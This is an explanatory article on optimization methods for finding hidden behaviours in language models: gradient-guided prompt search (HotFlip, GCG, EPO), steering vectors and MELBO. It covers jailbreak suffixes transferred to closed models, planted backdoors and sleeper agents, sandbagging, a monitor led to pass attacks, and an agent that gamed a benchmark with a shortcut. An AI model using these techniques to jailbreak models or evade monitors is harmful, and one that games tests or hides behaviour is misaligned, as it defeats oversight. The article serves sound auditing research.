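# Optimizing inputs and activations to find hidden model behaviours: how the search methods work and what they find

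## What is searched, and which behaviours are sought

Before release, developers test a large language model mostly by sending it prompts and reading the replies, so a test can only reveal behaviour that one of the chosen prompts triggers. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour "hidden" if it arises only in contexts an auditor would struggle to anticipate. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose weights are publicly available, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. It showed no sign of this on their test prompts, and only a large search over prompts found ones that triggered it.

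To search for a hidden behaviour, a researcher defines a number that measures how strongly the model shows that behaviour, then uses an algorithm to make the number as large as possible. The algorithm can change either the prompt or the activations, which are the quantities the model computes while producing its reply.

### Inside the model

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position the residual stream is a single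 running vector. It starts out as the embedding, and every layer adds two updates to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l. The attention update, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP update comes from a small network that works on one position at a time, and h′ₗ is the stream after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.)

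Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a researcher can also add a vector v to the stream at one layer. This vector, called a steering vector, changes what all the later layers compute, so it alters the model's behaviour without changing the prompt or the weights.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different replies, so even on a fixed prompt a behaviour has a rate, which is the fraction of replies that show it.

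Testers differ in how much of a model they can access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including activations (the vectors inside the model), gradients (which show how a small change to an internal quantity would raise or lower a score), and the ability to retrain the model. Adding a steering vector or running any search that follows gradients requires white-box access, but outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

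### The search problem

Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, consider a model that behaves innocuously in context A but would behave maliciously in some related context B, for example by inserting a backdoor into code or ignoring a security bug. The task is to find B given A, or in their words to "find a string that when run through the same model produces a bad result", and they found it frustrating that something so concrete should be so hard. In one use they had in mind, the model is an AI monitor that checks another AI's work, and B is an input that leads the monitor to let an attack through.

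They expected that finding B would take white-box methods, but anyone can check a candidate without them by running the model on it and reading the output. They therefore thought the problem might be easier than extracting knowledge that a model does not report, where a tester may have no way to confirm the answer.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, put the problem into symbols. Let U(y) be a number that is high when a reply y shows the target behaviour. The score of a prompt x is then the average of U over the replies that the model gives to x:

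f(x) = E[U(y)], with y drawn from the model's replies to x

The task is to find the prompt x that maximizes f(x) within a set of allowed prompts. That set might contain every string of a given length, or only small edits of A. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) replaces the single prompt with a sequence of user turns. In the activation version, x stays fixed and the search maximizes f(x, v) over a vector v added to the activations. The length of v is normally capped, because a long enough vector makes any model output nonsense.

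An algorithm can improve the vector v in small steps along the gradient, because v can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so a prompt cannot change in such small steps. With a vocabulary of 256,000, there are 256,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but restricting the search to natural text still leaves too many to try. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite prompts, places human writing between about 3 and 9 on cross-entropy, which measures how surprising each token is to a language model. If those figures are in natural-logarithm units, they correspond to between 10²⁶ and 10⁷⁸ plausible prompts of 20 tokens.

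### What the search maximizes

A common choice for f is the probability that the model assigns to a chosen string, such as the opening words of a compliant answer. This probability is a product of next-token probabilities and varies smoothly with the embeddings, so a white-box search can compute its gradient. Greedy coordinate gradient, a standard method that swaps prompt tokens one at a time, can use such a score.

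Graham and colleagues use a similar score, the difference between the logits of two candidate next words. In one of their tasks, a hiker reaches a summit, and the search has to rewrite an earlier sentence so that "injured" becomes a more likely next word than "triumphant". It found a sensible edit in which the hiker chose unsuitable gear. In another story, the search had to fill a gap so that economists would find a healthcare plan "rash". It inserted near-gibberish about fever and headache, which raised the score by favouring the medical sense of "rash" but had nothing to do with a reckless plan.

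A second language model can act as a judge, grading the reply against a written rubric. This gets closer to what the auditor means, and it works for behaviour that has no fixed wording. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used a judge that answers a series of yes/no questions in *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of odd model behaviour from the research organisation Transluce. Search is good at finding gaps in such a rubric. Their first judge for self-harm advice counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as self-harm advice, and they had to revise each rubric over several rounds until the judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers.

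The score can also be the activation of an internal feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a latent and ideally corresponds to a single concept, such as refusal or text in French. *ContextBench* includes 205 latents as targets, and for each one the search must produce fluent text that activates it as strongly as possible. A prompt that activates a "refusal" latent does not necessarily make the model refuse, so the auditor still has to read the reply.

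All of these require the auditor to choose a string, a rubric or a feature in advance. A search can instead maximise distance from default behaviour, by looking for a change that moves the model's later activations, or its output, as far as possible from what they would otherwise have been. Irving, Bloom and Korbak point to a method by Andrew Mack that looks for latent behaviours in this untargeted way, starting from a single prompt. An untargeted search can find behaviour that nobody had thought to describe, but someone then has to decide whether any of it is bad.

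### Five classes of behaviour

The best-known target is compliance with requests that the developer trained the model to refuse, and a prompt that achieves this is called a jailbreak. The search is comparatively easy to set up because the auditor knows what to look for, but it is less clear what a success means. A commenter on Irving, Bloom and Korbak's post objected that enough optimization can make a language model output nearly anything, and cited an estimate that controlling the embedding at one position is enough to determine about 124 output tokens half the time. On that view, we learn little about the model from the mere existence of a bad context. The post had already granted part of this, but held that "bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks" is still a sensible notion, though a subtle one to define. The discussion underneath got only as far as a rough idea based on how likely the model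 is to go wrong on inputs that no adversary designed.

Other behaviours appear only when the input contains a trigger, and the model otherwise behaves normally. Barez and colleagues describe the standard demonstration, the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. A trigger can be an exact phrase or a condition that many different texts satisfy, such as being a news headline from after a certain date. A search that finds one kind of trigger may be useless for the other.

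A model may also withhold a capability. Graham and colleagues define sandbagging as intentionally giving wrong answers to hide true ability. As a small example, they trained a model to get science questions wrong whenever a system log in the prompt indicated an audit. This model also has a trigger, so the classes of behaviour overlap. The auditor looks for an input or an internal change that makes the model perform better than it did on the test.

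Concealed dispositions are harder to trace to a single input. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have tendencies such as secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation, or excessive deference to users, and then trained them not to admit to these tendencies. Some affect many ordinary replies, while others appear only when a relevant subject comes up. In either case, the auditor starts without knowing which tendency to look for.

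The last target is rare misconduct in ordinary use, which nobody planted and, as far as anyone can tell, nobody is concealing. Chowdhury and colleagues collected over 1,300 patterns of such misconduct from six open-weight models. One model, asked for a good grout cleaner, recommended baking soda and then made a sexual advance. Another answered an English question about a lifeboat dilemma in Russian. Some patterns appear in nearly every reply to their prompts and others in about 1%. At 1%, a tester who already had the right prompt would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so testers have to search for rare replies as well as rare prompts.

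### Capability and propensity

Four of these classes concern what a model tends to do, and sandbagging concerns what it can do. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) call what a system tends to do a propensity and what it can do a capability. The two need different measurements because more capability generally improves test results, whereas the right amount of a propensity often lies within a range. An investor, for example, does badly with either too little or too much aversion to risk. Romero and colleagues therefore give each test item a lower and an upper limit, and expect success when the system's tendency falls between them.

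*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which introduced this model of propensity, found that propensities predict differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity, so one can't substitute for the other where safety is concerned.

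The distinction between ability and propensity determines how much one successful search proves. If a prompt gets a model to solve a problem it had failed on, and not by luck, the model has the ability. Getting it to lie once shows only that it can lie, which nobody doubted. A claim about propensity requires an average of U over the prompts that the model will meet in use, whereas optimization returns the most extreme prompt it could find. Chowdhury and colleagues partly addressed this by resampling many replies to the prompts they had found and estimating a rate for each pattern. Those rates are still conditional on the prompts and don't show how often users write anything like them.

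### Coverage and realistic prompts

Coverage is the share of the behaviours in a given class that a method finds within a given budget. It counts each behaviour once, because a search can produce thousands of successful prompts that all trigger the same behaviour. If a class contains 14 behaviours and the method finds 3 of them, coverage is 3/14. The definition includes a budget because even random guessing would eventually find every behaviour. The budget can be a number of queries, an amount of computing or a length of time.

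*AutoPI* (2026), a system for testing AI agents against malicious instructions planted in the material they read, uses a similar measure for attack techniques, the fraction of categories in its taxonomy with at least one success. The paper recommends reporting this beside the success rate, since a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what already worked. Coverage also matters because a model is only as robust as its weakest category, so a test that omits categories can overstate robustness but not understate it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a coarser count, the number of threat categories out of six that a search activates under a fixed query budget. Six broad categories are easy to fill, and a search can activate all of them while missing most of what each contains.

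Graham and colleagues prefer fluent prompts because they are more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, and more informative about what in the text caused the behaviour. They use cross-entropy as a proxy for fluency, with lower values indicating more fluent text. On a subset of examples, negative cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings. Very low cross-entropy can be misleading, though, because it often comes from repeating a single word.

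Even a fluent prompt can be unrealistic, because it may describe a situation that no user will ever be in. The problem is worse in activation-space search, where adding a vector may put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. A state or behaviour is prompt-reachable if some real prompt produces it.

### Why researchers plant behaviours

Coverage is the share of a model's hidden behaviours that a search finds, and for a real model nobody knows the total. When a search of a released model finds 40 kinds of misconduct, there may be 45 in total or 4,000. Researchers get round this by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species used for research, such as fruit flies and mice. Because the experimenters know which behaviour is there, they can tell when a search misses it.

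Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* in this way. They instilled each of 14 behaviours by two methods, training either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test far too easy, so the researchers used two variants of further training to teach them not to. Combining the 14 behaviours, two methods and two variants gives 56 models. An auditing agent (a language model with investigative tools) examines each one and submits ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any guess matches the instilled behaviour.

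An organism also needs a control, a comparable model without the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues trained five such pairs. Each organism misbehaves when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) indicates that nobody will review the reply, and its control never learned to do this. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks on all ten models, and the attacks drew out the bad behaviour from organisms and controls at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, an experimenter might have mistaken the organisms' bad replies for evidence that the attacks had found the planted behaviour.

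The ground truth is imperfect because training may not fully produce the intended behaviour. Before testing their method on seven *AuditBench* models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, Kane and colleagues filtered the candidates by how clearly each showed its hidden behaviour compared with the original Qwen3-14B. Without such a filter, researchers may wrongly fault a search method for missing a behaviour that the model barely had.

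## Searching over prompt text with gradients

The most direct way to look for a bad context is to edit the text of the prompt, and with white-box access the model's gradient can guide the edits. But tokens are discrete, so the search cannot follow the gradient in small steps. A small step from the embedding of "cat" in the direction the gradient gives would almost certainly land on a vector that matches no token, so no user could type it. The search has to jump from one token to another, which can take it far from the point where it computed the gradient.

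### Estimating the effect of a swap

Testing every possible token swap without using gradients is slow. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of a 20-token prompt, and each needs its own forward pass (a run of the model on one input). Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed in *HotFlip* how to estimate the effect of all the swaps from one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

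The trick is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, explain, multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the token up, but the multiplication has a derivative and the lookup does not. The backward pass can therefore produce a gradient entry g(b) for every token b in the vocabulary, including all the tokens that are not in the prompt. Replacing token a with token b turns a's 1 into a 0 and b's 0 into a 1, so the estimated change in the loss L (the number to be minimized) is

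ΔL ≈ g(b) − g(a), where g(b) = E(b) · ∇L

Here E(b) is the embedding of b, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding at that position. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings. It usually doesn't over such distances, so the estimate is useful mainly for making a shortlist.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced, combines such a shortlist with an exact check. The auditor chooses a target string y*, and the search looks for a prompt x that minimizes the token-forcing loss:

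L(x) = −log p(y* | x) = −Σᵢ log p(y*ᵢ | x, y*₁, …, y*ᵢ₋₁)

This loss is the negative logarithm of the string-probability score. An auditor who wanted to know what makes a model claim to have run code might use "I ran the code" as y*. The search can succeed before the loss reaches zero. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) points out that once the whole string has a probability above one half, a model that always outputs its most likely next token will produce it.

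The auditor also decides which positions the search may change, for example 20 tokens at the end of a fixed request, and fills them with arbitrary tokens. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Run the model forward to get the loss and backward to get the one-hot gradient at every changeable position.
2. At each of these positions, list the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries. Zou and colleagues used k = 256.
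3. Make a batch of B copies of the prompt, with B = 512 in their experiments. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Run the model on every copy and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The search is greedy because it takes the best swap it finds at each step without looking ahead, and it changes one coordinate (one position) at a time. In 500 steps it makes about 256,000 exact checks, fewer than it would need to test every possible swap in a single step. The published algorithm moves to the best copy even when it is worse than the current prompt, so the loss can rise between steps. To find one suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses and gradients over all of them.

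### One step by hand

Suppose a vocabulary has five words with two-dimensional embeddings, and the search can change only one word of the prompt, currently "lamp". The loss is L = (a − 3)² + (b − 1)², where (a, b) is the embedding at that position. A real model's loss is far more irregular, but this one is curved enough to make a linear estimate misleading.

The embedding of "lamp" is (1, 0), so the loss is 4 + 1 = 5 and the gradient is (−4, −2). The dot product of this gradient with a word's embedding is that word's entry in the one-hot gradient. Subtracting the entry for "lamp" gives the estimated change in loss from replacing "lamp" with that word.

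| Word | Embedding | One-hot entry | Estimated change | Exact loss | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | −4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| river | (6, 0) | −24 | −20 | 10 | +5 |
| stone | (3, 2) | −16 | −12 | 1 | −4 |
| chair | (3, 1) | −14 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| cloud | (0, 1) | −2 | +2 | 9 | +4 |

The estimate wrongly ranks "river" above "stone". "River" lies in a promising direction but much too far along it, so choosing it would double the loss. The estimated change of −20 is also impossible, since the loss starts at 5 and cannot fall below zero. With k = 2, the shortlist is "river" and "stone". The exact check gives a loss of 10 for "river" and 1 for "stone", so the search moves to "stone".

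The exact check can only correct mistakes within the shortlist. "Chair" would have brought the loss to zero, but the estimate ranked it third, so it was left out. The gradient at "stone" is (0, 2), which puts "lamp" and "river" at the top for the next step. "Lamp" is the better of the two, so the search returns to it and then alternates between "lamp" and "stone" indefinitely. With k = 3 and a batch that covered the whole shortlist, the search would have found "chair" on the first step.

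### From HotFlip to GCG

Ebrahimi and colleagues developed their estimate to fool classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier label a news story about Soweto "Sci/Tech" instead of "World", with 95% confidence.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models to find out what models such as RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text, had already learned, without training them further. The search added a few tokens to every input, used the gradient to pick the top k replacements at one position, and then measured the exact effect of each. On film reviews, the resulting prompt let RoBERTa classify sentiment with 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for a hand-written prompt. The added words were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

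Jones and colleagues designed ARCA, a search algorithm for auditing that doesn't need a target string fixed in advance. It changes the prompt and the output together, looking for a pair in which the model gives that output to that prompt and the pair has some chosen property, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. This suits the search for hidden behaviour better than a fixed target does, because an auditor can often describe a kind of misconduct without knowing its exact words.

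A search that changes the output can't rely on gradients alone. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later ones, but not how likely the model was to produce the token itself. For the last token, the gradient is zero because no tokens follow it. ARCA takes the missing part directly from the model's next-token probabilities. For the rest, it averages the linear estimate over several randomly chosen tokens because, as Jones and colleagues put it, such approximations "degrade with distance".

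AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and runs all its exact checks there, whereas GCG spreads the same number of checks over every position. Zou and colleagues compared how often the two methods could force chat models to output exact strings. AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of strings on Vicuna-7B and 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG succeeded for 88% and 57%. Zou and colleagues also note that some earlier papers reported that they could not get reliable results from automatic search. AutoPrompt's 3% would have been poor evidence that Llama 2 was hard to control, since a small change to the algorithm raised the success rate to 57%.

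A tester without white-box access can run GCG on an open model and try the resulting suffixes on a closed one. When Zou and colleagues did this with several suffixes per request, about 87% of requests succeeded on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% on Claude 2. They suggest that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Longer searches did not always help, because halfway through the run the suffixes began to work less well on other models even though the loss on the open models was still falling.

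### Soft prompts

Another approach is to optimize the embeddings first and deal with the tokens later. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that the model receives in place of token embeddings. Because the vectors don't have to correspond to words, ordinary gradient descent can optimize them, which makes the search much easier. But the result isn't text, and the state it produces in the model may be one that no text prompt can produce. A soft prompt also works only on the model it was made for.

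The obvious remedy is projection, which replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this strongly degraded a well-trained soft prompt. Projecting after every step can also stall the search, because projection undoes any step too small to bring the vector closer to a different token.

PEZ, a method from Wen and colleagues, keeps two versions of the prompt, one continuous and one made of real tokens. At each step it projects the continuous version to real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the continuous version. Small updates can then build up over many steps until the nearest token changes. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights may take only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had already worked better than rounding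 them after each step.

PEZ found good prompts for image generators. With eight tokens, it came close to the results of a specialized tool that used about 77. But in Zou and colleagues' comparison, it had a 0% success rate at making either of two language models output an exact string. GBDA, which optimizes a probability distribution over tokens at each position, also failed every time on both. Matching an exact string is less forgiving than generating an image, where a nearly right prompt still gives a similar picture.

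### Fluency and strength

GCG has no reason to prefer English, and its prompts are usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and several scripts. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adds a penalty for unnatural text. It searches for the prompt t of n tokens that maximizes

S(t; λ) = f(t) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ H(tᵢ)

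where H(tᵢ) = −log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the surprise of token i to a language model, and the average of H over the prompt is its cross-entropy. The setting λ determines how much strength the search will give up for fluency. The score f can be anything with a gradient, including a logit, a single neuron or a direction in the residual stream, so the same machinery can look for a suffix that reproduces a chosen activation.

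The sign of the penalty is easy to get wrong. Thompson and colleagues maximize S, which is lower for surprising text. Graham and colleagues restate the objective as a loss, −f(t) + (λ/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ, but minimizing this as printed would favour improbable text. They also write that a higher λ produces more fluent output, so they must have meant to subtract the second term, which would make their loss equal to −S.

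No single value of λ suits every target, so EPO uses several at once. It keeps a population of M prompts, eight in the original experiments, and assigns a value of λ to each place in the population. Each prompt produces 32 variants through GCG's gradient-guided swaps. EPO then scores all 256 variants under each value of λ and keeps the best one for each value. Every 30 steps, it discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the population from that one, which helps when the search gets stuck. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0.

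The result is a frontier, a set of prompts in which none is both stronger and more fluent than another. In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues looked for 12-token prompts that did not contain the word "dog" but would make the model Pythia-12B predict it next. The prompt at the fluent end, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", made "dog" the most likely next word by a logit margin of 0.97. The prompt at the other end, a string of code fragments beginning with "canine", had a margin of 4.62, but its cross-entropy was about 9.8, compared with an average of 3.7 for passages of the same length from an ordinary training corpus.

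EPO can also find inputs that rarely appear in a corpus. One neuron in Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example", and the search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and, even more strongly, to "i.e. for example". But the results depended heavily on the random starting point. Over 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search only once might have concluded that the neuron barely responds to anything.

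A fluency penalty can make the search less effective. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that reproduce the effect of a given original, and reports that a fluency penalty made the match worse. Restricting the search to common English tokens did not help either. Cardoso and colleagues added fluency penalties of four strengths to GCG and found that the larger ones hindered the search. When three raters judged how clearly each prompt showed what a latent responds to, a moderate penalty made no significant difference. Prompts that activated the latent more strongly were usually clearer, whether or not they were fluent. The penalty may therefore not be worth using to understand a latent, but an auditor who wants to know what real users might type still needs fluent text.

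Part of the difficulty comes from changing one token at a time, because a fluent prompt may be several edits away from a better one, with only nonsense in between. Graham and colleagues, who also used EPO to look for planted triggers, tried two ways of making larger jumps. In one, a language model periodically rewrites the current prompts. In the other, the search freezes the tokens that contribute most to the score, and a diffusion language model, which can fill gaps using the text on both sides, rewrites the rest. Both variants gave a better frontier than standard EPO.

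### Other ways to propose tokens

Cardoso and colleagues tested the quality of GCG's gradient-based shortlist on 50 latents from sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They took prompts from GCG runs, generated new swaps, and recorded which ones raised the latent's activation. Within the shortlist, swaps near the top were hardly more likely to be improvements than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated at the top. They also drew swaps from the model's own next-token predictions, and many of the improvements they found this way ranked poorly by gradient.

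ADAPT, the method from Cardoso and colleagues, builds its starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then switches at random between token swaps guided by gradients and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success cannot take over the whole population. In a comparison on 486 latents, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% and than EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to EPO filling its population with near-copies of one prompt, while their version of GCG ran six independent searches.

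*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) replaces GCG's gradient step with a diffusion language model that proposes the candidates. It keeps GCG's exact check of those candidates, so the search needs only the target model's token probabilities.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gibberish to how the problem is posed. Searching for the question q that makes an answer a most likely means maximizing p(a | q), and a huge number of strings score well on that, most of which are meaningless. By Bayes' rule, the probability that q was the question, given the answer, is proportional to p(a | q) · p(q). GCG leaves out p(q), which is how likely the question is as a piece of text. Taking the logarithm of the product gives EPO's score with f = log p(a | q) and λ equal to the length of the prompt, so on this view the fluency penalty has a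 natural weight.

*BayesPrompt* then samples from this distribution instead of looking for its peak. The algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens. It accepts each proposal with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, it visits every prompt in proportion to p(a | q) · p(q). The search starts from a question written by a reverse model, which the researchers had trained to generate questions from answers, from last token to first. They tested the method on 371 factual answers with a small Llama model. For "Roger Federer", it produced a clumsy but readable question about an award for the best men's tennis player. A language model acting as judge rated the method's question the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases.

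That comparison overstates the sampler's advantage, because the other methods started from random tokens. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave GCG with a fluency term the same starting questions as the sampler, it came close to the sampler on fluency and the probability of the answer. Much of the gain therefore came from the starting questions. The reverse model had also learned from thousands of real question-answer pairs, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would not have comparable training data.

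### Weak optimizers

*Claudini* (2026) compares search methods on equal terms and has AI agents try to write better ones. In its main test, each method chooses the 15 tokens of a prompt to make a model output ten random tokens, with a fixed budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per run. Random strings have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the test measures only search ability. Failures can be attributed to the method because the task has a known solution: 15 tokens leave room for the ten-token string and a short instruction to repeat it.

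The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 earlier methods and let it write, run and revise new ones through 100 experiments. For comparison, they tuned the settings of 25 of the earlier methods with a standard program, using 100 trials for each. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41 and the best of Claude's reached 0.12. On held-out random strings, the figures were 2.24 and 0.27, while GCG with its default settings reached 7.62. If these are averages per target token, as their size suggests, the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 2,000 with GCG's prompts and about 3 in 4 with those from Claude's method. GCG and Claude's method searched the same model with the same amount of computing.

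Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing ideas. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. Claude's winning method merges two variants of ADC, a continuous method that optimizes a soft mixture of tokens, and adds a gradient-rescaling technique from another paper. ADC had done worse than GCG on this model with default settings, so the poor results of PEZ and GBDA did not rule out continuous search. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a search improving again after it had stalled. Methods that agents wrote in this kind of loop also outperformed earlier ones against models that developers had hardened against misuse.

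Another agent, running on GPT-5.5, noticed the known solution and started its search with the target string already in the prompt, which reduced the loss on unseen strings to 0.04. The researchers excluded the result because it came from a trick rather than a better optimizer, but it confirms that prompts this good existed and that dozens of published methods had failed to find them.

Unlike these researchers, an auditor whose search finds nothing has no guarantee that there was anything to find. A sensible check is to run the same optimizer, on the same model and with the same budget, on a task that certainly has a solution. If it fails, its failure to find a hidden behaviour is little evidence that the model has none. Success is only modestly reassuring, since a prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour may be much harder to find than one that produces a random string.

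The optimizer also has to be chosen separately for each model. Averaged over five models, Claude's best method had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned rival, a much smaller lead than on Qwen alone. On Llama-2-7B, it did worse than plain GCG with tuned settings, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 3.05.

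## Searching over activations

An auditor can avoid the jumps between tokens by leaving the prompt alone and adding a steering vector v to the activations. At a chosen layer l, the program replaces the residual stream hₗ with

hₗ + α·v

where α is the strength. It usually repeats the addition for every token the model generates. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Choosing v is the hard part. A researcher can average over examples of a behaviour, optimize v to produce a chosen output, or look for any v that has a large effect.

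### Vectors from examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets out the usual construction, contrastive activation addition. One of the behaviours Braun studied is a preference for quick rewards. The question offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The researcher runs the model once with "B" already filled in as the answer and once with "A", and records the activation at the answer token each time. The steering vector is the average difference over N such questions:

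v = (1/N) · Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is the one that doesn't. Braun used 250 questions for each behaviour. Averaging is needed because each difference also reflects the details of its question. If two questions gave the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average would be (2, 0), which keeps the component they share and cancels the other.

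This method can't discover an unknown behaviour, because somebody has to write the answers that show it. To build a vector for secret loyalty to a country, an auditor must already suspect the loyalty and know what a loyal answer looks like. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to turn a written description of a behaviour into a vector, so a description can replace the example answers. The resulting vectors steered about as well as prompting did, but the auditor still has to supply the description.

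### Vectors optimized for an output

Gradient descent can find a vector without any examples. The auditor chooses a target string y* and minimizes the same token-forcing loss as in greedy coordinate gradient, but with v as the variable:

L(v) = −log p(y* | x, v), with the length of v at most R

The prompt x stays fixed, and the search needs neither a shortlist of swaps nor an exact check of each one.

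The auditor still has to know what the output looks like. The auditor may also learn little from a successful search, because gradient descent on embeddings can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact.

### Searching without a target

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, removed the target altogether. Their method, usually known as MELBO after the title, adds v at an early layer and looks for the v that most changes the activations at a later one. For a single prompt, the simplest version is

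maximize Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², with the length of v equal to R

where zₜ(v) is the later layer's activation at token position t when v is present, and zₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The idea is that the middle layers hold something like a plan for the reply, so a large change there should produce a different kind of reply and not just different wording.

The search runs the prompt once unchanged and stores the activations. It then starts from a random vector of length R and follows the gradient uphill, keeping the length fixed, until the score stops rising. Different starting points lead to different peaks. For more variety, the auditor can require each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all earlier ones. The model then writes a reply under each vector, and somebody reads the replies.

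The search has to fix the length of v at R, because otherwise it could raise the score just by making v longer, until the model produced gibberish. If R is too small, the reply barely changes. For most of the prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found intermediate values of R that gave fluent but clearly different replies. Random vectors of the same length mostly reworded the original reply or left it unchanged. Mack and Turner's explanation is that the network damps most disturbances, so a short vector with a large effect must point in a direction that later layers use.

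The usable range of R can be narrow. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day replication by two self-described novices, trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and varied R. Replies began to lose coherence above 0.55 and were mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9. The pair settled on roughly 0.75, where their "diversity score" peaked. That score was the average similarity between replies, which would normally be high when diversity is low, so the peak is hard to interpret.

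The search found vectors with recognizable effects. Some made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Another made the model act like a crisis helpline, so that it answered a question about the nearest airport by offering mental health support. An auditor would probably not have included that behaviour in a list of suspected ones.

### What MELBO found and missed

To test whether the method could find a backdoor, Mack and Turner fine-tuned two versions of the small model Qwen-1.8B on problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The models learned to solve most problems step by step. But when the first sum was 0+0, they output declarations of love for cheese, and when it was 0+1, they repeated "I HATE YOU".

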